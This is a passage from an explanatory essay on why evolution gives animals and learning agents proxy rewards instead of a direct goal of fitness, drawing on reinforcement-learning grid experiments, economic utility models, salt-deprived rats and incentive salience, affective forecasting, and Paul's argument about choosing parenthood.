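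These animals are learning agents, programs that choose actions, observe the results, and adjust their later choices to get more reward. Developers of AI systems use the same method, called reinforcement learning. An agent's reward function scores its experiences as good or bad. Researchers score its whole life with a separate fitness function, so they can compare agents rewarded for fitness itself with agents rewarded for other things.

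### A grid with food and water

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put agents in a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner held food and another held water. Their positions differed between agents but stayed the same for each agent's whole life. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one point to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but thirsty agents could not eat. After drinking, an agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

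The agents used a method called Q-learning. For every situation *s* and action *a*, an agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow, and updates it after each action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\bigr]$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is its new situation, α sets how fast the estimates change, and γ (0.99 in these experiments) makes later rewards count for slightly less. Because each estimate depends on the next one, the value of a meal gradually spreads back to the steps that led to it. An agent whose only reward is for eating can therefore learn to value water, but only after it has happened to drink and then eat often enough for the estimates to change.

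Singh and colleagues allowed the reward to depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. For each one they simulated lives of 75,000 steps, starting every agent with no knowledge of its grid, and calculated average fitness. The fittest agents had this reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
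| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty than when it is not, even though drinking does not count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The bottom row oddly gives a higher reward for being thirsty after a meal, but agents were so rarely in those states that this probably means little.

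Agents needed water in every grid, so a reward function with a built-in dislike of thirst was always useful, but each agent had to learn where the water was because its location varied.

### Opening empty boxes and looking for worms

A second experiment put the food in two boxes. When an agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before it escaped. The box then stayed open for about ten steps on average before closing and refilling. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

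Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions for this world. In the version with the late food, the best one gave −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step but only −0.01 for a hungry step in which a box was half open. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could eat the food as soon as it arrived. Agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. They also tended to wait beside one box for it to close, while agents with the best reward function ran between the two boxes and ate from both. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* compares the early box-opening to play, which brings a young animal little immediate benefit but teaches it skills it will need.

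The largest difference occurred in a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Each time the agent ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only from the same square, and it planned as if what it could currently observe was all the relevant information. The search included rewards that combined eating with doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place.

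| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger weight on novelty | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for worms did much worse than one with no reward. It expected worms where it had found them before and usually got stuck. An agent rewarded for novelty kept checking all the corridors.

### Why limited agents do better with proxies

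The worm-eater was limited by its poor memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let an agent remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. It ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps without any reward for novelty. Over the same long runs, the agent without this memory ate about 745 with the best reward. Rewarding novelty had made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

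Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead an agent could plan, using the same corridors but letting the agent see the worm from anywhere. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead, the most it ever needed to reach the worm, did as well as possible when its only reward was for eating. Without any planning, an agent acted at random whatever its reward. Rewarding novelty helped agents between these extremes a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

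A third limitation was the agent's model of the world. One grid had a dark passage with two squares that the agent could not tell apart, and the agent kept going in and coming out on the same side. It ate about 138 worms per 10,000 steps. The best reward function penalised actions whose results the agent predicted badly, and added a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried, so that it would learn about the grid. Agents with this reward took the long way round and ate 895 worms, so an aversion to prediction error can be a proxy for fitness. The best possible agent that avoided the passage would eat 903.

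A short lifetime also limits what an agent can learn. In the experiments with water and boxes, an agent rewarded only for fitness could learn everything it needed if it had unlimited time in an unchanging world. Within one lifetime it learned too slowly, and a dislike of thirst or a liking for opening boxes helped it learn faster.

These results are less surprising than they may seem, because the fitness-based reward was always among the candidates, so the best reward could not do worse. The researchers also designed most of the worlds around a particular weakness and chose candidate rewards they expected to help. One exception is a standard problem in which an agent has to swing a two-jointed arm above a line. A reward for height helped there too, except when the agent's estimates were coarsest.

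*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited computing power because they show only that helpful reward functions exist. Finding one took a search through many simulated lives. That is a serious drawback for an engineer, but less of an objection to the evolutionary argument, since in nature the search takes place over generations and no individual has to do it.

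The simulations give agents that want fitness an unrealistic advantage. These agents received their reward as soon as they ate, but real animals, as Tooby and Cosmides pointed out, cannot observe fitness when they act.

### Populations that evolve their own rewards

Singh and colleagues tested reward functions from a list instead of simulating natural selection. Ackley and Littman (1992) had already simulated it in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated organisms inherited a way of judging whether their situation was getting better or worse, and learned during life to act in ways that improved it, without an outside teacher telling them which actions were good. Populations that could both learn and evolve survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that could only learn or only evolve. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far past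 the original time limit. It flourished for a long time but eventually died out.

*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that learning can improve an animal's fitness only if the animal has an innate way of telling good results from bad. Pain does this for injuries. Such a system has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

### Too few children to learn from

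Economists have asked a similar question about utility functions, which represent what people want. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, answer it by separating information that selection can build in from information that the individual can find out. Food has been good for fitness throughout a very long evolutionary history, so selection can build in a desire for it. The location of food changes too fast to be built in, but the individual can learn it. An animal that wants food and uses its own knowledge to get it therefore benefits from both kinds of information.

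Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to a manager who knows more about daily operations. They also explain why the individual should not simply want offspring and learn from experience how to get them. Suppose one way of life, A, produces two offspring with probability ⅔ and one otherwise, while another, B, produces two with probability ⅓ and one otherwise. An individual with no innate preference tries each once, then commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie.

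| Offspring from trying A | Offspring from trying B | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4/9 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2/9 | Either |
| 1 | 1 | 2/9 | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 1/9 | B |

The individual chooses B, the worse option, with probability 1/9 + ½ × 4/9 = ⅓. After choosing, it can expect ⅔ × 5/3 + ⅓ × 4/3 ≈ 1.56 offspring. An individual with an innate preference for A can expect 5/3 ≈ 1.67. The second type grows about 7% faster per generation, so its numbers double relative to the first in ten generations.

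More trials would help, but too slowly. By the time it had tried each option ten times, the individual would have had about 30 offspring, and it would still choose wrongly about 6% of the time.

An innate preference for A stops being useful if A stops being the better option. Wanting food avoids this problem. If A is better because it provides more to eat, an animal that wants food can compare the two options over a few weeks of meals, without waiting for any offspring, and can switch if the food moves. A utility function therefore helps with choices that no ancestor faced. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that individuals whose utility reflects the expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to unfamiliar odds, using a simple rule and no beliefs about probabilities.

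### Tastes that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, focus on animals that misunderstand causes. They prove that an agent that interprets its information correctly and wants only descendants gains nothing from also liking food or sex for their own sake, because it will already eat and mate exactly as much as it should, given what it knows. If it misjudges the consequences of its actions, liking some of those actions for their own sake usually improves its choices.

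In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an animal can eat or go without. If it eats, its probability of surviving to breed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the dangers involved, and it judges this probability perfectly. If it goes without, the probability is always ⅓, but the animal perceives it as a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that wanted only to survive and breed would eat whenever eating seemed safer, and would succeed 50% of the time. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that selection favours a liking for eating as strong as the animal's desire for an extra ⅓ chance of success. This liking raises its actual success rate to 52.5%. If the animal knew both probabilities perfectly, it would succeed 55.6% of the time and the liking would be useless.

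Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can more easily change what an animal likes than improve its understanding. Making people like carrots slightly more is much easier than giving them innate knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body. People also cannot learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births quickly enough for the knowledge to be useful.

How strongly an animal likes something need not match how valuable that thing is. A liking corrects the mistakes an animal makes when it is close to undecided, so the animal does not need a separate liking for a valuable action it already understands. For example, people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it do not also have to enjoy courtship.

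Samuelson and Swinkels explain temptation in a similar way. Ancestral hunters could often judge correctly that a hunting trip was too dangerous, but could seldom be sure that there would be no famine next year. They therefore did well to trust their own judgement about hunting but distrust any clever reason for leaving available meat uneaten. Discomfort at the sight of uneaten food would push them to eat despite such reasons. It would also explain why people find cashews harder to resist on the table than in the cupboard.

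The theory explains why such tastes evolved, but it doesn't show that a well-informed person should rely on them. People now understand reproduction far better than their ancestors did, and the Uppsala records suggest that planning for descendants doesn't have to be complicated.

### Why satisfaction adapts

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) offer an explanation for why people get used to good fortune. They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and that people cannot detect very small differences in it. Happiness then works best as a measure of how well someone is doing if its range covers the outcomes that are currently likely, and adjusts when those outcomes change.

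Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100 points and people notice only differences above 5 points. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 1,000 fruits, someone choosing between two orchards will not notice a difference of 40 fruits, which is worth only 4 points. If harvests are usually between 400 and 500 fruits, a scale covering just that range makes the same 40-fruit difference worth 40 points. When harvests improve to between 600 and 700, the scale has to move or every orchard will score 100. After it moves, the person can again tell good orchards from bad, but is no happier on average than before.

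In Rayo and Becker's model, the reference point that fixes the scale depends on the person's past results and those of their peers, because both carry information about what is achievable. The model therefore predicts envy as well as habituation.

Robson and Robalino simulated this kind of adjustment in 2025. Their agent could tell two outcomes apart only if at least one of nine thresholds lay between them, and the thresholds moved towards the more common outcomes. After 20,000 periods, the average outcome rose permanently from 0.5 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's average utility rose sharply but then fell back to its original level. By their formula for errors, the agent would choose the worse of two outcomes about 14% of the time if the thresholds stayed in their old positions, compared with 5% after they had adjusted.

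Although the agent's satisfaction is an excellent guide to its next choice, it poorly reflects how well the agent is doing. Robson and Robalino are more cautious about whether utility in this sense is the same as the happiness people report. They find the evidence that choices adapt compelling, but think it is less clear whether pleasure does.

### How proxies fail

A proxy can fail because an agent pursues it too hard. In the grid with food and water, a small penalty for thirst produced the fittest agents, but some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that agents kept drinking and ate too little. In the second experiment, some agents kept both boxes open more often than the fittest agents did, but didn't take the time to eat. Water and open boxes help only up to a point, and a reward function that doesn't reflect this will lead a capable agent to pursue them beyond that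 point.

New conditions can also stop a proxy from tracking fitness, as cheap sugar does. If the worms always came back to the same corridor, the agent rewarded for novelty would waste most of its time exploring the other two. Not every change has this effect. Sorg and colleagues tested the reward function that suited the grid with the dark passage in a different grid, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. An agent with this reward got 97% as much food as one with the best reward they found for the new grid. Both obstacles made the agent's predictions fail, so avoiding places where they failed still helped it get food.

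In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that having many goals protects animals against failures of this kind. They suggest that each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, and that the goals track fitness better when balanced than when one takes over, as in addiction. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and other parts of the brain settle conflicts between them.

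To see how this could work, suppose an animal has ten hours a day, and its fitness is the number of hours it spends feeding multiplied by the number it spends drinking. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. Now suppose its hunger becomes twice as strong as its thirst, and each drive weakens as the animal satisfies it, so the animal feeds for twice as long as it drinks. Its fitness falls only to 6.7 × 3.3 ≈ 22. If it had no thirst at all, it would feed for all ten hours and its fitness would be zero.

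Much of the protection in this example comes from each drive weakening as the animal eats or drinks. If the drives stayed equally strong, the animal would spend the whole day on the stronger one, and the other would be no help. Addictive drugs may be so harmful partly because they keep a desire strong after it would normally have faded.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues draw on examples from brains, human groups and game-playing programs, but do not test whether animals with more drives are fitter. In the simulations, adding a second reward raised fitness only when the weights were suitable. Having several proxies also gives little protection if one change makes them all misleading. In a supermarket, for example, the appetites for sugar, fat and salt can all steer a shopper towards unhealthy food.

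## Salt-deprived rats and the value of states never experienced

The fittest simulated agents had a built-in dislike of thirst, but they were thirsty many times and could learn from it. Selection can also prepare an animal for a need it has never had. A laboratory rat gets plenty of salt in its feed and may never run short of it. If it suddenly does, it will go straight to something it has avoided for days because of its salty taste.

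### The lever that became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this with twelve female rats. They fitted each rat with a thin tube leading into its mouth so that they could deliver liquids it would refuse to drink. Occasionally a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a pulse of water three times as salty as the sea ran into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by no liquid.

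How the rats responded to a lever did not affect what they got. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns what follows a signal. In instrumental conditioning, by contrast, what the animal gets depends on what it does.

The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats overnight with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not find out that strong salt would now taste good.

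The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and gnawing it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out.

Approaches to the sugar lever did not increase, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to metal objects. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats may have learned from the sugar lever that a lever can be worth approaching. That could explain why they chewed the salt lever instead of, say, searching the floor, but it doesn't explain why their feelings about salt had changed.

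Later that day the rats received the salt water again. They licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. That night the rats drank 20.7 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 ml in their normal state.

Robinson and Berridge tested the rats again after their sodium levels had recovered, still without liquids, and the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever. The rats' most recent tastes of the strong solution had been pleasant, so those tastes cannot explain the change. However, the rats had been free to drink weaker salt water in the meantime, and may have learned from that as their appetite for it faded.

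To see which parts of the brain were involved, Robinson and Berridge took 21 other rats and measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium, Fos rose by 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and by over 450% in the area that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage without the lever produced smaller rises in fewer regions. The behaviour is much stronger evidence than these measurements, because the 21 rats were divided among four conditions and Fos shows where neurons were active but not what that activity did.

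### Why a record of past rewards predicts avoidance

Many models of learning give each cue a single stored value and change it only when the animal experiences an outcome. If *V* is the value of the lever and *r* is how good or bad the liquid that follows it is, the simplest rule, a cut-down version of the one the simulated agents used, is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Suppose strong salt scores −1.3 and α, the speed of learning, is 0.2. After 50 pairings, *V* is almost exactly −1.3. The injections change the rat's body but give it no new outcome to learn from, so *V* is unchanged when the lever next appears, and the rat should avoid it.

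Presenting the lever without salt makes it less repellent but never attractive. Each presentation has an *r* of zero, which raises *V* to −1.04 after one trial and about −0.14 after ten. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Reward Bases* about temporal-difference learning, the standard version of this idea. This method predicts that the rats will avoid the lever until they taste the salt and find it better than expected.

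Keeping separate records for different bodily states would not have helped these rats, because they had never encountered the lever while short of sodium. Their nearest experiences were the 50 or more encounters in their normal state, all of which were bad.

### The incentive-salience model

Kent Berridge and his colleagues explain the result with incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue or a reward attractive and worth pursuing. They call it "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the appeal of the rewards they predict, and Toates added in the 1980s that this appeal depends on the animal's current bodily state.

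Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. The brain keeps the learned value of a cue but adjusts it, each time the cue appears, by a factor κ (kappa) that represents the present state of the body:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here *r*ₜ is the learned value of the reward paired with the cue, *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) is the value of whatever comes later, and γ discounts that later value. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. When the body's state changes, κ either multiplies *r*ₜ, giving κ*r*ₜ, or shifts it, giving *r*ₜ + log κ.

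The table applies both versions to a salt lever with a learned value of −1.3 and nothing of value to follow, using natural logarithms.

| κ | Shifted value, −1.3 + log κ | Multiplied value, −1.3 × κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal state) | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −0.61 | −2.60 |
| 4 | +0.09 | −5.20 |
| 5 | +0.31 | −6.50 |

Multiplying makes an unpleasant cue more unpleasant as the need grows, so Zhang and colleagues use the shifted version for salt. In that version, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7. They use multiplication when a cue becomes more or less attractive without switching between good and bad. For example, an amphetamine injection makes a cue for sugar more exciting.

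A negative κ could have made the lever attractive, but it would have ranked the salt solutions in the wrong order. Suppose a rat has learned values of −0.5, −1.3 and −2 for three increasingly strong solutions. Reversing the signs would make the strongest solution the best. Adding 1.61 to each value instead gives +1.11, +0.31 and −0.39, so the mildest is still the best.

Zhang and colleagues had evidence for the model before the lever experiment. They recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, while rats heard one tone previously followed by strong salt and another previously followed by sugar. In normal rats, only the sugar tone produced vigorous firing. In rats newly short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, although the rats had not tasted salt since becoming short of sodium.

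The formula describes the reversal but only partly explains it. It doesn't determine the size of κ, so a modeller can choose a value that fits. More importantly, a stored value of −1.3 doesn't specify which taste was unpleasant. Sodium shortage should not make a lever attractive if the lever had come before a bitter liquid with the same value. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own κ, which acts mainly on the cues for that appetite's rewards. This requires the rat to remember that the lever goes with saltiness in particular. Robinson and Berridge likewise conclude that the lever became attractive because the rats remembered the salty taste itself. The rats had only ever found the salt unpleasant, so remembering how good or bad it had been could not have made the lever attractive.

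Millidge and colleagues build this memory into the learning rule. In their model an animal learns a separate value *V*ᵢ for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, and adds them up according to its present needs *m*ᵢ:

$$V = \sum_i m_i V_i$$

Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and no sugar. If salt has a weight of −1.3 in a well-fed rat and +0.3 in a rat short of sodium, the lever's value changes from −1.3 to +0.3 as soon as the weight does, and the sugar lever's value stays the same. The rat has learned how much salt to expect, and the state of its body sets the weight.

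This model works only if salt is on the list from the start, which Millidge and colleagues assume because sodium is so important to survival. They also predict that dopamine neurons will differ in which kinds of reward they respond to most, and they found signs of this when they reanalysed recordings from a monkey offered juice and banana. But they had only 19 neurons from one animal, so the support is preliminary, as they acknowledge.

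Other recordings confirm that dopamine signals depend on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty taste reduces the activity of dopamine neurons in normal rats, but in rats short of sodium it produces larger peaks than sugar does. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food triggered less dopamine release once rats had eaten their fill, even though the cue had not been paired with the food again. The lever experiment is more striking than either result, because the first concerns the taste itself and the second concerns a state that every rat knows well.

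### Rats that have to find out

Experiments on instrumental conditioning seem to show the opposite. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe work from the late 1980s by Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without giving them either reward.

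Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, so the rats should have pressed the lever more if it had earned them sugar water. They did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Otherwise, it made no difference which reward the lever had earned. Dickinson and Dawson used the term "incentive learning" for learning what an outcome is worth in a bodily state by consuming it in that state.

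Bernard Balleine found the same thing when hunger fell. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry pressed just as much after a large meal, unless they had previously eaten those pellets when full. Rigoli (2026) adds in *On the origin of the reward function* that when pressing produced pellets, the full rats gave up after a few trials. They could easily learn that they didn't want the food, but they had to eat some first.

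Lopez and colleagues tested whether this also holds for thirst. They let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution either when thirsty or when not, then trained them all to press for it while thirsty. The final test took place without the solution.

| State when first drinking the solution | State in the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
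| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The third row is surprising because these rats had just had unlimited water, yet they worked at least as hard for a drink as the thirsty rats did. Rats slowed down only if they had once tried the solution when not thirsty. In a further experiment, 36 rats earned one solution by pressing and another by pulling. They had drunk only one of the two when not thirsty. When tested while not thirsty, they did less of the action that had earned that solution. A general loss of interest in the cage would have reduced both actions equally.

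Part of the answer may be that salt is special, since a shortage can kill and learning about it by trial and error would be dangerous. But Robinson and Berridge point out that rats newly short of sodium have also failed to pursue actions that would earn salt until they had tasted it again. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, such rats pressed more in a box where they had previously drunk salt water. However, those whose presses had earned the salt pressed no more than those whose presses had earned plain water and who had got their salt free. The appetite made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, but did not direct them to the action that had produced it.

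### The flap in front of the food

A better explanation came from Balleine's observation in 1992 that a change in hunger affected lever pressing and visits to the food tray differently. After pressing the lever, a rat usually had to push open a flap to reach the tray. Full rats with no incentive learning kept pressing the lever but seldom pushed the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but often went to the tray.

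*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) brings together several tests of this difference. Removing the flap made pressing the last action before eating, and pressing then responded to hunger straight away. When the team trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for food, full rats did less of the second action but not of the first. After the rats had eaten some of the food while full, they did less of the first as well.

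This helped explain conflicting evidence from the psychologist Robert Rescorla. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they had consumed one of the foods. The rats immediately did less of the action that had earned that food, without tasting it again. In similar experiments, Balleine and Dickinson had found that rats kept pressing until they retasted the food and found it disgusting. But Rescorla's food tray had no flap to open, so pressing and pulling were the last actions before the reward.

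The 2005 experiments also tested this explanation with illness. Thirsty rats performed one action and then another to get sugar water. Half of them received an injection immediately afterwards that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, some of the rats drank the sugar water again after the illness, which reduced only the first action.

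When Balleine and colleagues brought the sugar water back, the rats that had been ill soon gave up both actions, so they had learned that the first action led to sugar. Each group had only eight rats, but several experiments using hunger, fullness and illness have found the same pattern. A change in a reward's value immediately affects actions close to the reward, but it affects more distant actions only after the animal has experienced the reward at its new value.

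### Byrnes's hypothesis

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, has proposed a mechanism that would explain both sets of results. On his account, older parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain innate circuits with rules such as "if the body is short of sodium and a salty taste is coming, treat this as good". These circuits contain no information about levers, so they depend on other parts of the brain, which learn during life to predict bodily events like an imminent taste.

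In the lever experiment, the rat's brain has learned that the lever means salt is about to arrive. It makes this prediction whatever the body's state, and in response the innate circuit produces disgust in a normal rat and interest in one short of sodium. The rat can therefore behave differently without any change in the prediction or the circuit.

Byrnes suggests that predictions of particular tastes fade quickly with time and distraction. A rat about to press a lever still has to walk to the tray and open it, so it isn't yet expecting to taste anything and the innate circuit has nothing to respond to. The rat relies instead on a more general prediction of how well things will go. That prediction extends further ahead, but it is learned from experience, and the rat may never have drunk sugar water while thirsty, in which case it has had no chance to learn it.

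Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and the thought of watermelon was pleasant, so he set off to buy more. He began to feel sick only when he got near the stalls, at the prospect of eating it straight away, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis and mentions alternatives. One is that rats predict some tastes better than others, regardless of timing. Another is that the state was not entirely new, because a rat may have once been slightly short of sodium, eaten something slightly salty, and generalised from that.

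The second possibility is hard to exclude. Two researchers repeated the test of hungry rats made thirsty, but used weaker sugar water, and the rats favoured it without any incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every rat had drunk when thirsty before the experiment started. Generalising from a faintly salty pellet to a solution three times as salty as the sea is a much larger step, though, and the rats had already had 50 unpleasant experiences of that solution.

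Researchers could test the hypothesis by adding a delay between the salt lever and the salt. If predictions of taste fade quickly, rats that learned with a delay of, say, 20 seconds should show a much weaker reversal, even if they had learned to avoid the lever just as firmly. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with rats raised from birth on a diet that never let their sodium fall. If those rats still approached the lever at once, they could not be generalising from earlier shortages.

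### A goal without any idea of fitness

Byrnes had written that the genome was "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they need it, and that it had succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objected that this makes the result sound simpler than it is. Selection favoured rats that left more descendants, but rats have no concept of descendants. Instead, they have complicated machinery that makes certain imagined states attractive, including states they have never been in, because those states resemble ones that mattered to their ancestors. Yudkowsky argued that people find the rat's goal simple and natural because they share much of this machinery.

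Byrnes replied that he was speaking metaphorically, and he and Yudkowsky don't seem to disagree about what is in the rats' heads. "Imagined" may be too strong, since the rats only needed to expect a taste. Yudkowsky is right about fitness. The result doesn't support the motive reading, but it is very good evidence for the past-cause reading, because a rat's own life cannot explain a preference that fits a state it has never been in.

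The as-if reading fits behaviour in the cage less well than behaviour outside it. A metal lever contains no salt, and gnawing it had never produced any. In the wild, though, approaching things associated with salt usually leads to salt. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have chewed salty rocks.

Because rats can want salt before they have ever needed it, the experiment also shows that lack of experience is not what keeps selection from giving animals a desire for fitness. Selection could give rats a desire for salt because hormones signal the sodium level and the tongue detects salt, but animals have no way to perceive fitness.

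### Familiar feelings and unfamiliar ones

People can also act on states they know only from description, without the 50 pairings of lever and event that the rats were given. A couple can decide to have a child without having looked after one, and a healthy person can make plans for her own death. People can make such decisions by predicting how the outcome would feel, and psychologists have tested how accurate these predictions are.

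Early research found that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them and for how long. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* gives the examples of runners who expect to be more nervous in a race than they are, and voters who expect to feel worse than they do when their candidate loses. It adds that other studies have found underestimates or accurate predictions, so it is too simple to conclude that people generally overestimate.

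*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) asked 209 adults each evening to predict how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. People overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 or 3 points. They overestimated negative feelings by about 6 points when compared with ratings they gave during the day, but not at all when compared with how they remembered the day that evening. Predictions for a whole week were worse, and overestimated negative feelings by 16 points compared with ratings at the time.

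Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate at predicting their feelings in everyday life. That seems fair for average levels, but people were less accurate at predicting how one day would differ from another. When someone predicted a day 10 points more positive than usual for them, it turned out only about 2.6 points more positive. Much of their accuracy may come from knowing how they normally feel, knowledge that a person lacks when facing something completely new.

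Each morning in a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to. They expected it to be slightly worse than it was, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. These were ordinary unpleasant events, which most people have experienced many times. Like the rats that had once drunk the solution without being thirsty, the participants could draw on past experience.

### Choosing to become a parent

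In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people have no basis for making some choices. These choices give a person a kind of experience she could not have imagined beforehand, just as someone who had always lived in a black-and-white room could not have imagined seeing colour. They also change what she cares about. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

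1. People usually think they should decide whether to have a child by considering what it would be like for them.
2. To do this rationally, they have to judge how good or bad that experience would be.
3. They cannot judge this until they have had a child of their own.
4. Having the child may also change their preferences, so it is unclear whether the values they have now or the ones they will have later should count.
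5. So they cannot make the decision rationally in the way they think they should.

Paul doesn't conclude that having children is irrational. She suggests that people could instead choose based on whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become.

The third step is the easiest to question. A prospective parent can ask friends, read surveys of parents, and look after other people's children. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that she can also choose sensibly even if she is unsure how much she would value parenthood. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would rate it at +10 and a 30% chance of −5, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless.

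Paul replies that surveys describe other people, and that someone who chose by statistics alone would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life. This is a real drawback, but people accept it in other decisions. A patient choosing between two operations she has never had would be foolish to ignore how other patients felt afterwards. Pettigrew's calculation is less useful against the fourth step, since it doesn't settle whether the ratings should come from the prospective parent as she is now or from the parent she might become.

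The salt experiment bears on a different question, which is where the desire for a child comes from. Paul is concerned with what makes a choice rational, and assumes that people decide by estimating how an experience would feel. The rats wanted salt before they knew that it would taste good. Many people likewise long for a child without having worked out what parenthood would be like, and selection may have given them that longing directly. Nobody has shown this with an experiment like the lever one, and learning is much harder to rule out in people because they grow up surrounded by families.

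Even an innate longing for children would not answer Paul's argument. It could explain why people have children without showing that they will be glad they did, just as the rats' eagerness to chew the lever didn't show that chewing it would do them any good.

### Planning for one's own death

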